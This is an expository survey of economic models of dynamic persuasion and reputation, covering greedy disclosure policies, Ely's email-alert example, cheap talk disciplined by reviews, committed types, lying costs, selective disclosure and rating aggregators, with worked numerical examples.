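With several bad states, the greedy policy mixes good cases with the least harmful bad ones first. Suppose a buyer gains 2 from a good product, loses 1 on a mediocre one and loses 4 on a terrible one, and believes these states have probabilities of 20, 30 and 50 percent. The good state contributes an expected gain of 0.4. Including every mediocre case offsets 0.3 of that gain, and the remaining 0.1 allows the seller to include terrible cases with a total probability of 2.5 percent. The seller then makes a sale with probability 52.5 percent.

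Waiting can benefit the platform if it makes nearly harmless bad states more likely. In a marketplace version of a counterexample by Renault and colleagues, a buyer gains 1 from a good product, loses 1 on a defective one and loses only about 0.01 on a mediocre one. She initially believes the product has a 2 percent chance of being good and a 98 percent chance of being defective. Each night there is a 50 percent chance that the maker permanently replaces it with the mediocre version.

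The greedy seller sends the same message when the product is good, which has probability 2 percent, and when it is defective, with another 2 percent probability, so the chance of a sale is 4 percent. In all other cases the buyer learns that the product is defective. From then on it can only stay defective or become mediocre, so she never buys it.

If the seller says nothing on day one, then by day two the probabilities are 1 percent good, 50 percent mediocre and 49 percent defective. The chance of a good product has halved, but it is enough to offset the chance of a mediocre one, because the buyer loses so little on a mediocre product. The seller can therefore make a sale with probability just over one half. Even if each day counts for only half as much as the day before, waiting is worth at least 0.25 of a first-day sale, while the greedy policy is worth at most 0.08 in total. If there were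 only one bad state, the chance of a bad product that a given chance of a good one could offset would be the same every day, so the seller would not have this reason to wait.

The counterexample depends on an unusual initial belief. Its chain has *renewal shocks*, meaning that the state stays the same until a shock arrives, and every shock redraws it from the same distribution. For these chains, Renault and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal with any number of states if the buyer's initial belief matches the long-run chances. From any other initial belief, some optimal policy becomes greedy after a finite time, although they do not know whether that time has a fixed upper limit. The buyer's belief keeps drifting towards the long-run chances, and near them the greedy policy earns as much each day as any policy could.

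A platform that recommends long-established products can therefore use the greedy policy fairly safely. The policy is riskier for a new product or one that has just been through a scandal, because users' beliefs may be far from the long-run probabilities of the product's states. Even then, the greedy policy is optimal from any starting belief if the product has three possible states, only one of them is bad, and changes come as renewal shocks.

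### Whether patience helps the sender

Shaiderman (2025), in *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, proves that the sender's average payoff never rises as the sender becomes more patient, provided the receiver's initial belief matches the long-run probabilities of the states. The theorem covers any finite number of states and does not require renewal shocks. A completely impatient sender earns the one-shot commitment payoff, so more patient senders can earn at most that much on average. Jain finds the same limit for a sender without commitment, for a class of chains that includes those with renewal shocks.

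Shaiderman's proof supposes that the receiver sometimes forgets all past messages at random. Each time she forgets, her belief returns to the long-run probabilities of the states, and the sender can start again. Frequent forgetting has the same effect on the sender's problem as impatience, since both shorten the period over which today's message matters. A patient sender is like one whose receiver rarely forgets, and the receiver's memory limits what the sender can do.

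From other starting beliefs, a more patient seller can earn more. In the three-state counterexample, a completely impatient seller earns 0.04, while one that gives tomorrow half the weight of today earns a discounted average of at least 0.12.

### Telling a worker about her email

In the seller's problem, a doubtful buyer stays doubtful if the seller says nothing. *Beeps* (Ely, 2017) studies the reverse case, where the receiver starts out doing what the sender wants but gradually changes her mind as time passes. In the paper's example, a worker has just cleared her inbox. Emails arrive at random, once an hour on average, and she stops work to check as soon as she thinks mail is more likely than not to be waiting. The sender designs the computer's alert and wants her to work for as long as possible before checking.

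With no alert, she thinks after t hours that mail has arrived with probability 1 − e^(−t), which reaches 1/2 after ln 2 hours, or about 0.69. With an instant beep, as long as the computer is quiet she knows there is no mail, so she works until the first email arrives, after one hour on average.

An alert could also beep for only some of the emails. Ely's online appendix derives the expected working time when each email triggers a beep with probability z. For this arrival rate and threshold, the formula is

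[1 − (1/2)^(z/(1−z))] / z.

It tends to 0.69 as z goes to 0 and to 1 as z goes to 1, in line with the two cases above. The best value of z is about 0.8, which gives 1.17 hours.

| Alert | Expected hours of work |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Instant beep for every email | 1.00 |
| Instant beep for four emails in five | 1.17 |
| Beep 0.69 hours after the first email | 1.69 |

The delayed beep is the optimal policy. For the first 0.69 hours the worker hears nothing and keeps working as her belief climbs to 1/2. After that, if she still hears nothing, she knows that no email had arrived as of 0.69 hours ago. The chance that one has arrived since is exactly 1/2, so she keeps working. When the beep comes, she is certain that she has mail, and she checks. On average she works for the hour it takes the first email to arrive plus the 0.69 hours of delay.

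This is the greedy policy again. The sender reveals nothing while the receiver is willing to work. Once her belief is about to pass 1/2, the sender reveals just enough to keep it at 1/2 with the highest possible probability. The delay works because old information reveals a limited amount about the present.

The sender could get the same result without recording when the email arrived. From 0.69 hours onwards, the computer could check whether any mail is waiting and, if so, beep at random at a rate of two beeps per hour. At a belief of 1/2, the worker would then expect one beep per hour, as with the delay. Her belief would also stay at 1/2 while the computer was quiet, because the silence would lower it as fast as the chance of new mail raised it.

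This equivalence is an instance of Ely's *obfuscation principle*. As *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) summarises it, when the sender can commit, the receiver's current belief is the only state variable that matters for payoffs. A myopic worker acts only on her belief, so two alerts that produce the same path of beliefs are equally good for the sender. Each message must leave her belief unchanged on average, and between messages her belief must drift as the state's known rates of change imply. A policy that uses only the current state and her current belief can produce any path that meets both conditions, even if the sender knows the entire history.

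The principle reduces the choice of a rule for every possible history to a problem about a single number. The value function V is the concave envelope of (1 − δ)u + δV(f), where u is the sender's payoff today at each belief and f is the drift. A computer can find V by starting from any guess and applying the formula repeatedly. In *Dynamic Information Design (2020)*, by contrast, the receiver also plans ahead, and a policy for T rounds involves T × 2^T probabilities, or about 21 million for 20 rounds.

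In a variant of the email problem, the worker checks only when she thinks at least two emails are probably waiting. Ely shows that a delayed beep is still best, but the delay has to shrink over time. At first, it takes 1.68 hours for two emails to become as likely as not. As time passes without a beep, she grows more confident that one email is already there, so only one more would need to arrive. The delay therefore falls towards 0.69 hours. If it never shrank, she would eventually become suspicious enough to stop working and check.

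### When the receiver has more than two actions

The two-state theorem also depends on the receiver having only two actions. Ely adds a third by supposing that the worker concentrates better, and produces 5/4 instead of 1, when she is certain that there is no mail. Starting with silence, as in the original problem, would lose this extra output almost at once. The greedy policy would send messages from the start that either keep her certain or move her belief straight to 1/2. The optimal policy also begins with messages that keep her certain for a while, but the false alarm or real email that ends this phase moves her belief only to somewhere below 1/2. The computer then stays silent until her belief reaches 1/2, and uses beeps to hold it there.

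*Markovian persuasion with two states* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2023) solves a broad class of such problems in continuous time. In its example, a wine seller's buyers order more the better they think the wine is, but each extra case adds less to the seller's profit. The greedy policy is still optimal when buyers think the wine is worse than its long-run average. When they think it is better, the optimal seller alternates between silence and messages as their belief falls.

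Suppose, for example, that the long-run chance that the wine is good is 1/3. Buyers order one case if they think the chance is at least 1/2, and two if they think it is at least 3/4. The first case earns the seller 1 and the second adds 0.2. The seller discounts the future at the same rate as beliefs return to 1/3. The optimal policy is then as follows.

| Buyers' belief | What the seller does |
|---|---|
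| Above 3/4 | Stays silent |
| Between 0.56 and 3/4 | Sends messages that move the belief to 0.56 or 3/4 |
| Between 1/2 and 0.56 | Stays silent |
| Below 1/2 | Sends messages that move the belief to 0 or 1/2 |

A greedy seller would instead move every belief between 1/2 and 3/4 to one of those two endpoints. This gives the best chance of a two-case order today, but when that order doesn't come, the belief is at 1/2 and about to fall below it, which puts the one-case order at risk. A seller that aims for 0.56 rather than 1/2 accepts a slightly smaller chance of the two-case order in return for a period in which it is sure of the one-case order.

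Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues explain the pattern by two effects of repeated messages. Messages move a belief towards its long-run level faster than silence does, once the seller discounts for time, and they give the seller some time at the higher payoff. Below the long-run level, the seller wants the belief to rise, so both effects favour messages. Above it, the seller wants to slow the fall, which favours silence. Just above a threshold, the chance of returning to the next threshold up is small, so silence is better. Close to the next threshold, that chance is large enough to make messages worthwhile. The researchers conjecture that if buyers also learned the truth from outside at random times, the pattern would remain, but with longer stretches of silence.

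### Senders who are still learning

In all of these models the sender knows the current state. A platform launching a new product often does not know how good the product is, and finds out gradually from tests or early sales. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) models this case. The product's quality is fixed, but the sender's private estimate of it changes over time. This estimate is the changing state in the model, and because it can take many values, the two-state theorem does not apply.

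An example with two test results, one per period, illustrates the problem. The product is good with probability 1/2, and users adopt it if they believe the probability that it is good is at least 0.72. The first result is correct 75 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. Once users have adopted the product, the sender stays silent and they keep it.

After a good first result, the sender's own estimate is 0.75, a little above what users require. The greedy policy recommends adoption in all of these cases and in a few with a bad first result, so users adopt in period one with probability 25/47, or about 53 percent. The remaining cases all have a bad first result, and even a good second result would raise the estimate to only 0.57, which is too low for users to adopt later. If the sender waits for both results, it can persuade users with a probability of 64 percent, but they adopt a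 period later.

The best policy depends on the value of an adoption in period two relative to one in period one. When this ratio is at most 0.6, the greedy policy is best. When it is at least 0.955, the sender should say nothing until period two. At ratios in between, such as 0.8, the sender should persuade in period one but less often than it could, holding back some good first results for period two. Arieli and colleagues find that the greedy policy is optimal at any ratio if the second result is either uninformative or perfectly accurate, so better information later does not always strengthen the case for waiting.

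For many common ways of learning, including from a series of independent test results, they prove that an optimal policy is to recommend adoption in each period when the sender's estimate falls within an interval around the users' threshold. The interval excludes very high estimates as well as very low ones, because strong good news may be more useful later, when the sender can combine it with weaker cases in a recommendation that users will still follow.

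If the estimate moves by small random steps and the sender is impatient enough, the sender's optimal policy is to reveal everything it knows until users adopt, and then stop reporting. Users adopt when their belief is just high enough to make adoption worthwhile. Because they receive no further reports, they gain nothing on average from adopting, and they might have rejected the product had the reports continued.

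## Credibility that rests on a public record

In the models of changing states, the sender decides each day what to reveal but cannot misreport the result. Many real sellers can misreport, since they usually inspect a unit first and then write whatever they like about it. Buyers have only a seller's record to judge whether to believe the description.

Best and Quigley model this situation by keeping the seller and payoffs of the single encounter but introducing a new unit and a new buyer each round. The seller's messages are cheap talk. Each buyer who makes a purchase posts a review that matches the true quality with probability p, and every later buyer can read all past messages and reviews.

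If there were only one round, the buyer would ignore the seller, and the seller would sell nothing. Later buyers can use this babbling equilibrium to punish a seller who has a bad review by ignoring that seller for a while.

### What a lie has to cost

Suppose that buyers expect the truth. By recommending a bad unit, the seller gains a sale worth 1 and risks a bad review with probability p. If a bad review costs it L in later sales, lying does not pay as long as p × L is at least 1, so L must be at least 1/p. A heavier punishment would waste sales, because honest sellers get bad reviews too. A good unit draws a mistaken one with probability 1 − p, which costs the honest seller (1 − p)/p on average. Its payoff per round is therefore

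(1/3) × [1 − (1 − p)/p] = (2p − 1)/(3p).

The seller's payoff is 1/3 when reviews are always right, 1/4 when they are right 80 percent of the time, and 0 when they are no better than a coin toss. With commitment, the seller would earn 2/3.

For a very patient seller, the punishment is easy to express as a number of rounds. At p = 0.8, a bad review must reduce the seller's payoff by 1.25. Each round in which buyers ignore the seller reduces it by 1/4, so the punishment must last five rounds. An honest seller gets a bad review about once in every 15 rounds in which buyers listen, so they end up ignoring it a quarter of the time. Buyers know that the seller has been honest, but it would have no reason to stay honest if they left mistaken reviews unpunished.

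Suppose the seller tries to use the best one-shot policy and recommend half of the bad units. It must then be willing either to recommend a bad unit or to admit that it is bad. If the expected punishment for a lie were smaller than the 1 gained from the sale, the seller would recommend every bad unit, and if it were larger, none. The punishment must therefore equal the gain, so only the good units add to the seller's payoff, as under truth-telling.

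| Reviews that are right | Bad units recommended | Sales per round while buyers listen | Rounds in which buyers listen | Average sales | Buyers' average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1/3 | all | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 100% | half | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 80% | none | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 80% | half | 2/3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |

Persuasion therefore gains the seller nothing here, and it costs the buyers all of their surplus.

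A longer record does not solve the problem of noisy reviews. Buyers could judge the seller on 100 reviews at a time and punish it only if too many are bad. But a seller with few bad reviews after 90 rounds can recommend every remaining bad unit without failing the test. The next buyer has read the same reviews, so she knows this and does not buy. She trusts the seller only if it would lose at least 1 on average by lying to her in particular. Rating systems that hide part of the record from buyers can avoid this problem.

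### Three versions of the same problem

Best and Quigley show that a patient sender with perfect monitoring solves a problem very close to the one-shot problem. Let v be the sender's payoff from a message when the receiver believes it to the extent the policy warrants. The sender chooses a Bayes-plausible policy to maximise one of three quantities:

- **With commitment:** for each state, take the average v of the messages the policy sends in that state, then average over the states using the prior.
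- **With a public record and no commitment:** for each state, take the lowest v among the messages the policy sends in that state, then average over the states in the same way.
- **In one-shot cheap talk:** take the lowest v among all the messages the policy ever sends.

The second quantity uses the lowest v because later punishment cancels whatever the sender gains from better messages over the worst one. In cheap talk, the sender can send any message in any state, so all its messages must be worth the same to it, and it earns no more than it would from the worst of them.

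An example from Jain shows that the gaps vary from case to case. A think tank advises a lawmaker on which of two reforms is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank earns 2 if she passes reform 2, 1 if she passes reform 1 and 0 if she passes neither. She passes a reform only if she is at least 75 percent sure it is good. With commitment, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good and a third of the time when reform 1 is good.

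| Policy | Commitment | Public record, perfect monitoring | One-shot cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller: truth-telling | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Seller: recommend half of the bad units | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Think tank: truth-telling | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Think tank: push reform 2 in a third of the other cases | 5/3 | 3/2 | 1 |

The record recovers half of what the seller loses by lacking commitment, and three quarters of what the think tank loses.

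Best and Quigley prove that a patient sender who relies on a public record matches the commitment payoff if and only if monitoring is perfect and the best commitment policy never randomises within a state. The result excludes coincidences in which two messages are worth exactly the same.

The second condition lets the seller exaggerate a good deal. Suppose half of the bad units are scratched and half are dented, buyers dislike both equally, and reviews reveal which defect a unit has. The seller can recommend all the scratched units and none of the dented ones. Later buyers can check every message against this rule, so they need to punish the seller only for recommending a dented unit, which it never does. The seller makes a sale two times in three, as it would with commitment. When the bad units do not differ in this way, the seller can get the same result by using a coin toss that buyers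 can inspect afterwards.

### A seller that might be bound to its policy

So far, buyers have been certain that the seller would lie whenever lying was profitable. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) relaxes this assumption. Receivers see all past messages and true states, as with perfect reviews, but think that the sender may be a committed type. In the seller example, this type recommends every good unit and a fixed share of the bad ones, somewhat below half, regardless of what has happened before. The seller's *reputation* is the probability that buyers assign to this type.

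A sufficiently patient strategic seller earns at least roughly what the committed type would earn in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium, however small the initial probability that the seller is the committed type. If the committed type recommends 45 percent of the bad units, that payoff is 1/3 + 0.45 × 2/3, or about 0.63. The payoff guarantee follows from a general theorem of Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, and Mathevet and colleagues work out how the sender (here, the seller) behaves.

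The result is puzzling at first, because a strategic seller randomises only if it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Suppose its reputation is 0.5 and it recommends 55 percent of the bad units. The committed type recommends 45 percent, so buyers expect half of the bad units to be recommended and are just willing to buy. The seller's reputation then falls to 0.45 if it recommends a bad unit and rises to 0.55 if it admits that the unit is bad.

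In Best and Quigley's game, the best available future is the same after every history, so buyers can punish a lie only by making the future worse than it needs to be. Here the best available future depends on the seller's reputation, and it improves as reputation rises in all of Mathevet and colleagues' computations. The difference between the futures at reputations of 0.45 and 0.55 can offset the gain from a lie, even if buyers keep listening to the seller.

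When its reputation is very high, the strategic seller recommends everything and buyers still follow its recommendations. If the committed type recommends 45 percent of the bad units, this requires a reputation of at least 10/11. Mathevet and colleagues mention Volkswagen's diesel scandal as a possible case of a firm that abused buyers' trust at a peak of popularity. Earlier work by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson implies that buyers eventually learn the seller is strategic, and the limit of 1/3 applies from then on. But the more patient the seller is, the longer the profitable phase lasts, and that phase determines its average payoff.

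Mathevet and colleagues prove that, for any fixed level of patience, a committed type is nearly useless if the share of bad units it recommends is too close to the ideal of one half, unless the seller's reputation is already extremely high. If the committed type recommends 49.9 percent of the bad units, buyers at a reputation of 1/2 will tolerate at most 50.1 percent from the strategic seller. The two types then behave almost identically, so a lie lowers reputation only from 0.5 to 0.499, which is too little to deter a seller of ordinary patience.

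This result is compatible with Best and Quigley's because the two models make different assumptions about what buyers believe. Best and Quigley assume everyone knows the seller is purely strategic, whereas Mathevet and colleagues assume buyers think the seller might be one that randomises at a fixed rate. The result depends on that specific possibility. If buyers thought only that the seller might be perfectly honest, a patient seller could still earn no more than 1/3.

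### A seller that dislikes lying

Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, regards committed types as another way of assuming commitment. He asks whether a sender can do as well when everyone knows it will never act against its own interest. In his model, the sender loses c whenever its recommendation does not match the state. If c is below 1, the value of a sale, the sender would still lie to a receiver who trusts it. The cost is fixed, and only the sender knows it. Receivers see all past messages and states.

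If buyers knew c, the seller could earn no more than 1/3, however patient it was. Buyers trust its recommendations only if it sometimes admits that a unit is bad, so it would do just as well by always admitting it. Every other type can imitate the type with the highest possible cost. Pei proves that the same limit applies to that type, because it has no more trustworthy type to imitate.

Suppose the highest possible cost of lying is 0.5. If buyers always listened to a seller with this cost while it recommended half of the bad units, it would earn 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/2 per round. This is over its limit of 1/3, so buyers can listen in at most two thirds of the rounds. A seller with no dislike of lying that behaves the same way earns 2/3 in each of those rounds, or 4/9 on average across all rounds. If the highest possible cost is 0.9, buyers can listen in 10/11 of the rounds and the same seller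 earns about 0.61. As the highest cost approaches the value of a sale, every type's best payoff approaches its commitment payoff.

Adding more honest types can hurt the others. Suppose that some sellers have lying costs above 1, so they prefer to be honest even with a trusting buyer, and that one of them would never lie. The other honest sellers can always earn the truth-telling payoff by copying that seller, so they will not accept less. Sellers with low lying costs can then no longer lie while passing for one of them. Pei shows that the problem disappears if the seller can also send a free message at the start saying which group it belongs to.

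Pei's guarantee is weaker than the one from committed types, because he finds the best equilibrium for each type, while Mathevet and colleagues establish a minimum payoff that holds in every equilibrium. Pei describes his result as a proof of concept, because such equilibria are very hard to construct outside this simple game.

### When buyers see only past messages

Reviews are often missing. A patient may never learn whether a treatment was necessary, and a viewer cannot compare a recommended film with films she did not see. In *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2025) study the case where the public record shows the sender's past messages but not the past states.

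Suppose a seller has said "buy" in two thirds of all rounds. It may have recommended every good unit and half of the bad ones, or it may have recommended units at random. Both policies produce the same message counts, but only the first gives a buyer a reason to listen. Luo and Wolitzky ask when the buyer can rule out the second. Their main condition is that the informative policy is the seller's unique best choice among all policies with the same message counts. A strategic seller with those counts would then be using that policy, so a reputation for the counts is as good as a reputation for the policy.

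In pure cheap talk, the condition fails. The seller earns 1 per sale whatever the quality, so it does not care which units it recommends. The informative policy gives wrong advice about one unit in three, while random recommendations give wrong advice about five in nine. A seller that dislikes giving wrong advice even slightly therefore strictly prefers the informative policy, and no other policy that recommends the same number of units gives so little wrong advice. If buyers also think that the seller may be committed to a policy of this kind, a patient seller earns close to the commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium. The dislike of lying only has to break a tie, so it can be far weaker than the one Pei's sellers need.

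Lin and Liu's used-car dealer, by contrast, would rather sell its bad cars than its good ones, so a record of how often it sends each message cannot give it a reputation for recommending the good ones.

The result also depends on which other committed types buyers consider possible. If they think the seller may be committed to saying "buy" at random two thirds of the time, they cannot use the counts to tell this type from the useful one. The result then holds only if the useful type is sufficiently more likely than the random one.

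In a draft of *Marginal Reputation*, Luo and Wolitzky (2024) work out which policies a small lying cost can support. These include the seller's policy and any policy that never randomises within a state, but not every optimal policy. Suppose that the state is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the receiver's action is her estimate of it, and the sender earns 1 if that estimate is 1/3 or 2/3 and 0 otherwise. The best policy uses two messages, sending both in each state and each half of the time overall. A sender that dislikes lying even slightly would still send each message half of the time, but would send one only in state 0 and the other only in state 1. The receiver would then learn the state, and the sender would earn nothing.

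The draft also uses a standard bound that roughly indicates how long a reputation takes to build. Suppose that the seller always follows the committed type's policy and that buyers initially give this type a probability of β. The expected number of rounds in which buyers' forecast of the seller's messages is off by more than η is then less than 2 ln(1/β)/η². If η is five percentage points, the bound is about 3,700 rounds when β is 1 percent and about 7,400 when β is one in 10,000. A platform that makes millions of recommendations a day can tolerate that many, but the bound is of little use to a shop that makes a few hundred sales a year.

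Jain's message quotas work without committed types or a dislike of lying. Under these quotas, the seller can earn nearly 2/3 and the think tank nearly 5/3. Both earn more than with perfect reviews in Best and Quigley's model, even though their receivers know less. This is possible because a uniform equilibrium allows small gains from deviating.

Best and Quigley rejected quotas because a seller that discounts the future at all would rather use up its "buy" messages early. In a block of 300 days with 200 "buy" messages, it could make its sales 50 days sooner on average. At a discount rate of 0.01% per day, that is worth half a percent of its revenue. This gain is negligible under Jain's solution concept. But a buyer who knows that the seller will take even a tiny gain expects the first 200 messages to be "buy" regardless of quality, so she ignores them.

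Someone other than the buyers could impose the quota instead. In an example from an earlier draft by Jain, a university fixes the share of students who may receive each grade. The objection about timing is weaker here, because a professor has no reason to hand out all the top grades first.

When the state persists, the order of the messages is evidence too. In one of Jain's examples, the sender reveals the state on odd days and repeats the same message on the following even day. If it ever fails to do so, the receiver stops listening for good. She averages 7/3 per day, whereas no equilibrium that relies only on message counts gives her more than 2.

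The table compares what a very patient seller can earn under each set of assumptions.

| Model | What buyers see | What they think the seller may be | Seller's average payoff | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and Quigley | Messages and perfect reviews | Purely strategic | 1/3 | Best equilibrium |
| Mathevet and colleagues | Messages and true quality | Strategic, or committed to recommending just under half of the bad units | Close to 2/3 | Every equilibrium |
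| Pei | Messages and true quality | Strategic, with an unknown dislike of lying | 4/9 if the highest cost is half a sale, near 2/3 if it is almost a whole sale (for a seller with no such cost) | Best equilibrium |
| Luo and Wolitzky | Messages only | Strategic with a slight dislike of lying, or committed as above | Close to 2/3 | Every equilibrium |
| Jain | Messages only | Purely strategic | Close to 2/3 | Some uniform equilibrium |

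### Evidence the seller can leave out

In all of these models, the seller cannot choose which evidence enters the record, but real sellers often can. Drug companies must register certain trials and report the results, but they may run others after approval and delay or withhold what they find. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2025) cites DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's finding that only about 41 percent of 4,209 trials due to report to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019 met the deadline.

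In the model, the sender and receiver interact only once. The sender commits to a public test and discloses its result. It may then run more tests in secret and show only the results it likes. The receiver does not know how many extra tests the sender can run.

In the seller's problem, this freedom does no harm. The best public test leaves the buyer's belief either at 1/2, where she already buys, or at 0, where no further evidence can change her mind. The seller therefore has no use for more tests and can still earn the commitment payoff, whatever the buyer thinks about its capacity to run them.

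This changes if the buyer has a third action. Suppose she orders nothing if her belief that the product is good is below 1/3, two units if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three if it is higher. Her prior is 1/4. With full commitment, the best policy moves her belief to 1/3 with probability 3/4 and to 0 otherwise, which sells 1.5 units on average. But when her belief is 1/3, a seller with one more test could look for proof that the product is good and show the result only if it finds proof. It would then sell three units instead of two when the product is good, and lose nothing otherwise.

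The buyer expects this. If half of all sellers could have run such a test, the absence of proof lowers her belief from 1/3 to 1/5, and she orders nothing. A seller that never had a second test loses the order because other sellers might have hidden their results, and no equilibrium reaches 1.5 units. This case fits platforms whose users decide how much to buy or how long to watch better than platforms whose users only accept or decline.

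Dai and colleagues call a belief *non-credible* if the receiver still thinks some state is possible that the sender would gain by proving true. When higher states call for higher actions and the sender always prefers higher actions, the commitment payoff is safe for every distribution of capacities if and only if the best policy never produces a non-credible belief.

In Arieli and Stewart's model, the sender can also hide results but often avoids this loss, sometimes even when it might be unable to run any test. In their equilibria, a sender that discloses nothing gets the action it likes least, so it never gains by staying silent. The seller with three possible orders cannot rely on that response to silence, because it needs the buyer to order two units when it has no extra proof to show.

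If the buyer knows exactly how many extra tests the seller can run, the seller can solve the problem by running that many meaningless tests and disclosing them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. If she is almost sure of the number, the seller still gets close to its commitment payoff in some equilibrium. But if she cannot rule out any number of hidden tests, however large, there is also an equilibrium in which she assumes the worst about anything the seller has not proved. The seller then reveals everything in its first test and sells 0.75 units on average, half of what it could sell with full commitment.

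## Ratings and reviews as a substitute for commitment

On most online marketplaces, buyers see only what the platform chooses to publish about a seller's past, which may be every review, a star rating or just a badge. In models of this choice, the seller is the sender and the platform is a third party that designs the record buyers see.

The design matters because a full record lowers the seller's earnings. When reviews are right 80 percent of the time, Best and Quigley's seller earns 1/4 of a sale per round with a full public record, compared with 2/3 under commitment. Most of the gap, 1/3, arises because punishment has to cancel whatever the seller gains by recommending bad units. The other 1/12 comes from punishment for mistaken reviews of good units. Best and Quigley propose two devices to reduce these losses.

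### A coin under a cup

At the start of each round, the seller shakes a coin in a cup, turns the cup over on the table and looks at the coin. The buyer watches but cannot see the coin. The seller then learns the quality of the unit and sends a message. After the buyer decides, she lifts the cup and records heads or tails along with her review.

The seller recommends every good unit, and recommends a bad one only if the coin shows heads. The buyer doesn't know how the coin landed, so to her this is the same as the familiar policy of recommending half of the bad units, and she is just willing to buy. Later buyers know how it landed, so they can tell whether the rule allowed the seller to recommend a bad unit. They overlook a bad review if the coin showed heads, but if it showed tails, they respond to one by ignoring the seller for long enough that it loses 1/p, where p is the share of reviews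 that are right. When p is 0.8, the loss is 1.25.

| Unit and coin | Chance | Message | Value of the sale | Expected punishment | What the seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, heads | 1/6 | buy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Good, tails | 1/6 | buy | 1 | 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Bad, heads | 1/3 | buy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, tails | 1/3 | don't buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 0.625. The seller has no reason to break the rule, because recommending a bad unit on tails would gain it a sale worth 1 and lose it 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 in expected punishment.

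The coin removes the loss of 1/3, because the seller no longer has to be indifferent about the bad units it recommends. It also halves the loss from mistaken reviews, since those count only when the coin lands tails. Each round of attention is now worth 0.625 to the seller, so ignoring the seller for two rounds is enough punishment, compared with five under the full record.

If reviews are always accurate, a patient seller gets the full commitment payoff, and Best and Quigley prove the same for persuasion problems in general. The device does not require anyone to verify the seller's policy, but buyers must trust that the seller cannot choose how the coin lands or change the result afterwards. Best and Quigley suggest using a time-locked safe or a blockchain for this purpose. A marketplace could also draw the random number itself, show it to the seller and publish it after the sale.

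### Ratings that hide the details

Best and Quigley's second device is a *review aggregator*, which collects the reviews and tells buyers only whether the seller's current rating is good or bad. A good rating lasts for a fixed number of reviews. The aggregator then applies a statistical test. If the seller passes, it keeps its good rating until the next test. If it fails, it gets a bad rating for a fixed number of rounds, during which buyers ignore it. The seller knows when the next test is due but does not see the reviews. Buyers see neither the reviews nor the date of the test.

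Suppose that reviews of recommended units are right 80 percent of the time, so a good unit gets a bad review 20 percent of the time and a bad unit 80 percent of the time. The aggregator tests the seller after every 10,000 reviews. The seller passes if fewer than half are bad and otherwise gets a bad rating for 10,000 rounds. Apart from chance errors, a seller passes only if more than half of the recommended units were good, which a buyer needs to know before she follows a recommendation.

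Chance errors are small over so many reviews. For a given mix of units, the number of bad reviews typically varies by about 40, so a very patient seller needs only a small safety margin. If it sells about 4,850 bad units and 5,150 good ones between tests, it fails about one test in 80, and its sales average about 0.64 per round, slightly more than with the coin. Longer tests bring the average closer to 2/3.

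The scheme works only if buyers do not know when each test takes place. A seller that is even slightly impatient prefers early sales, so after each test it recommends every unit until it has used up its allowance of bad ones, which takes about 7,300 rounds. It then recommends only good units. A buyer who knew that a test had just taken place would learn nothing from a "buy" recommendation and would not buy. A buyer who knows only that the rating is good has to consider the whole period between tests, over which 51.5 percent of recommended units are good, so she buys.

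If buyers saw everything, they would again have to punish the seller for every bad review, and the seller's payoff would return to 1/4. Delaying the reviews is not enough in general, because buyers must also be unsure how far away the next test is. Best and Quigley assume that the aggregator shuffles the order in which buyers arrive, and mention random intervals between tests as an alternative. Many shopping sites show the number of reviews and their dates, which might let a careful buyer work out how far away the next test is.

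The test also has to use the reviews. A quota on "buy" messages would fail even with hidden dates, because an impatient seller would still use it up on the first units. A test based on reviews penalizes recommending a bad unit four times as heavily as recommending a good one.

The published version of Best and Quigley's paper (2024) shows more generally that coarse summary statistics can support, without loss, any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk.

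The aggregator still has to commit to its own rule. Best and Quigley argue that this is a weaker requirement, because the aggregator has no private information about quality and can publish the full history after each test to show that it followed the rule. It would have to do so without letting the next buyers work out how recently the test took place.

### How strict the test should be

In this example, an honest seller would get bad reviews on 20 percent of its sales, and a seller that recommended half of the bad units would get them on 50 percent. By setting the limit between these figures, the platform decides how the seller and its buyers split the gains from trade.

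Best and Quigley consider a platform that takes a fixed share of sellers' earnings. More sellers join when each earns more or when there are more buyers, and buyers respond in the same way to their own surplus and the number of sellers. Let εₛ and ε_c measure how strongly sellers and buyers respond to their own surplus, and γ how strongly each side responds to the size of the other. The platform's best choice is then

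seller's payoff / buyer's payoff = (1 + εₛ − γ²) / (γ × ε_c),

unless this falls below 1, in which case it demands complete honesty.

If all three responses are 1/2, the ratio is 5. The seller earns 5/9 per round and buyers gain 1/9, which means the seller recommends a third of the bad units and the platform tolerates about 44 percent bad reviews. With a full public record and an honest seller, each side would get 1/4, so the aggregator more than doubles the seller's payoff and cuts the buyers' by more than half. Buyers would gain from the aggregator only if reviews were right less than 60 percent of the time, because communication under a full record would then be worth very little. A platform that depended more on attracting buyers would choose a stricter test.

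### The 2002 rule for stockbrokers

Best and Quigley compare their aggregator with a real change in disclosure. In 2002 the National Association of Securities Dealers, a self-regulating body for US brokers, made its members publish the overall distribution of their stock recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60 percent before the rule to 51 percent almost immediately, and to 42 percent by the following year. Share prices also began to respond more strongly to "buy" recommendations, which suggests that investors found them more convincing.

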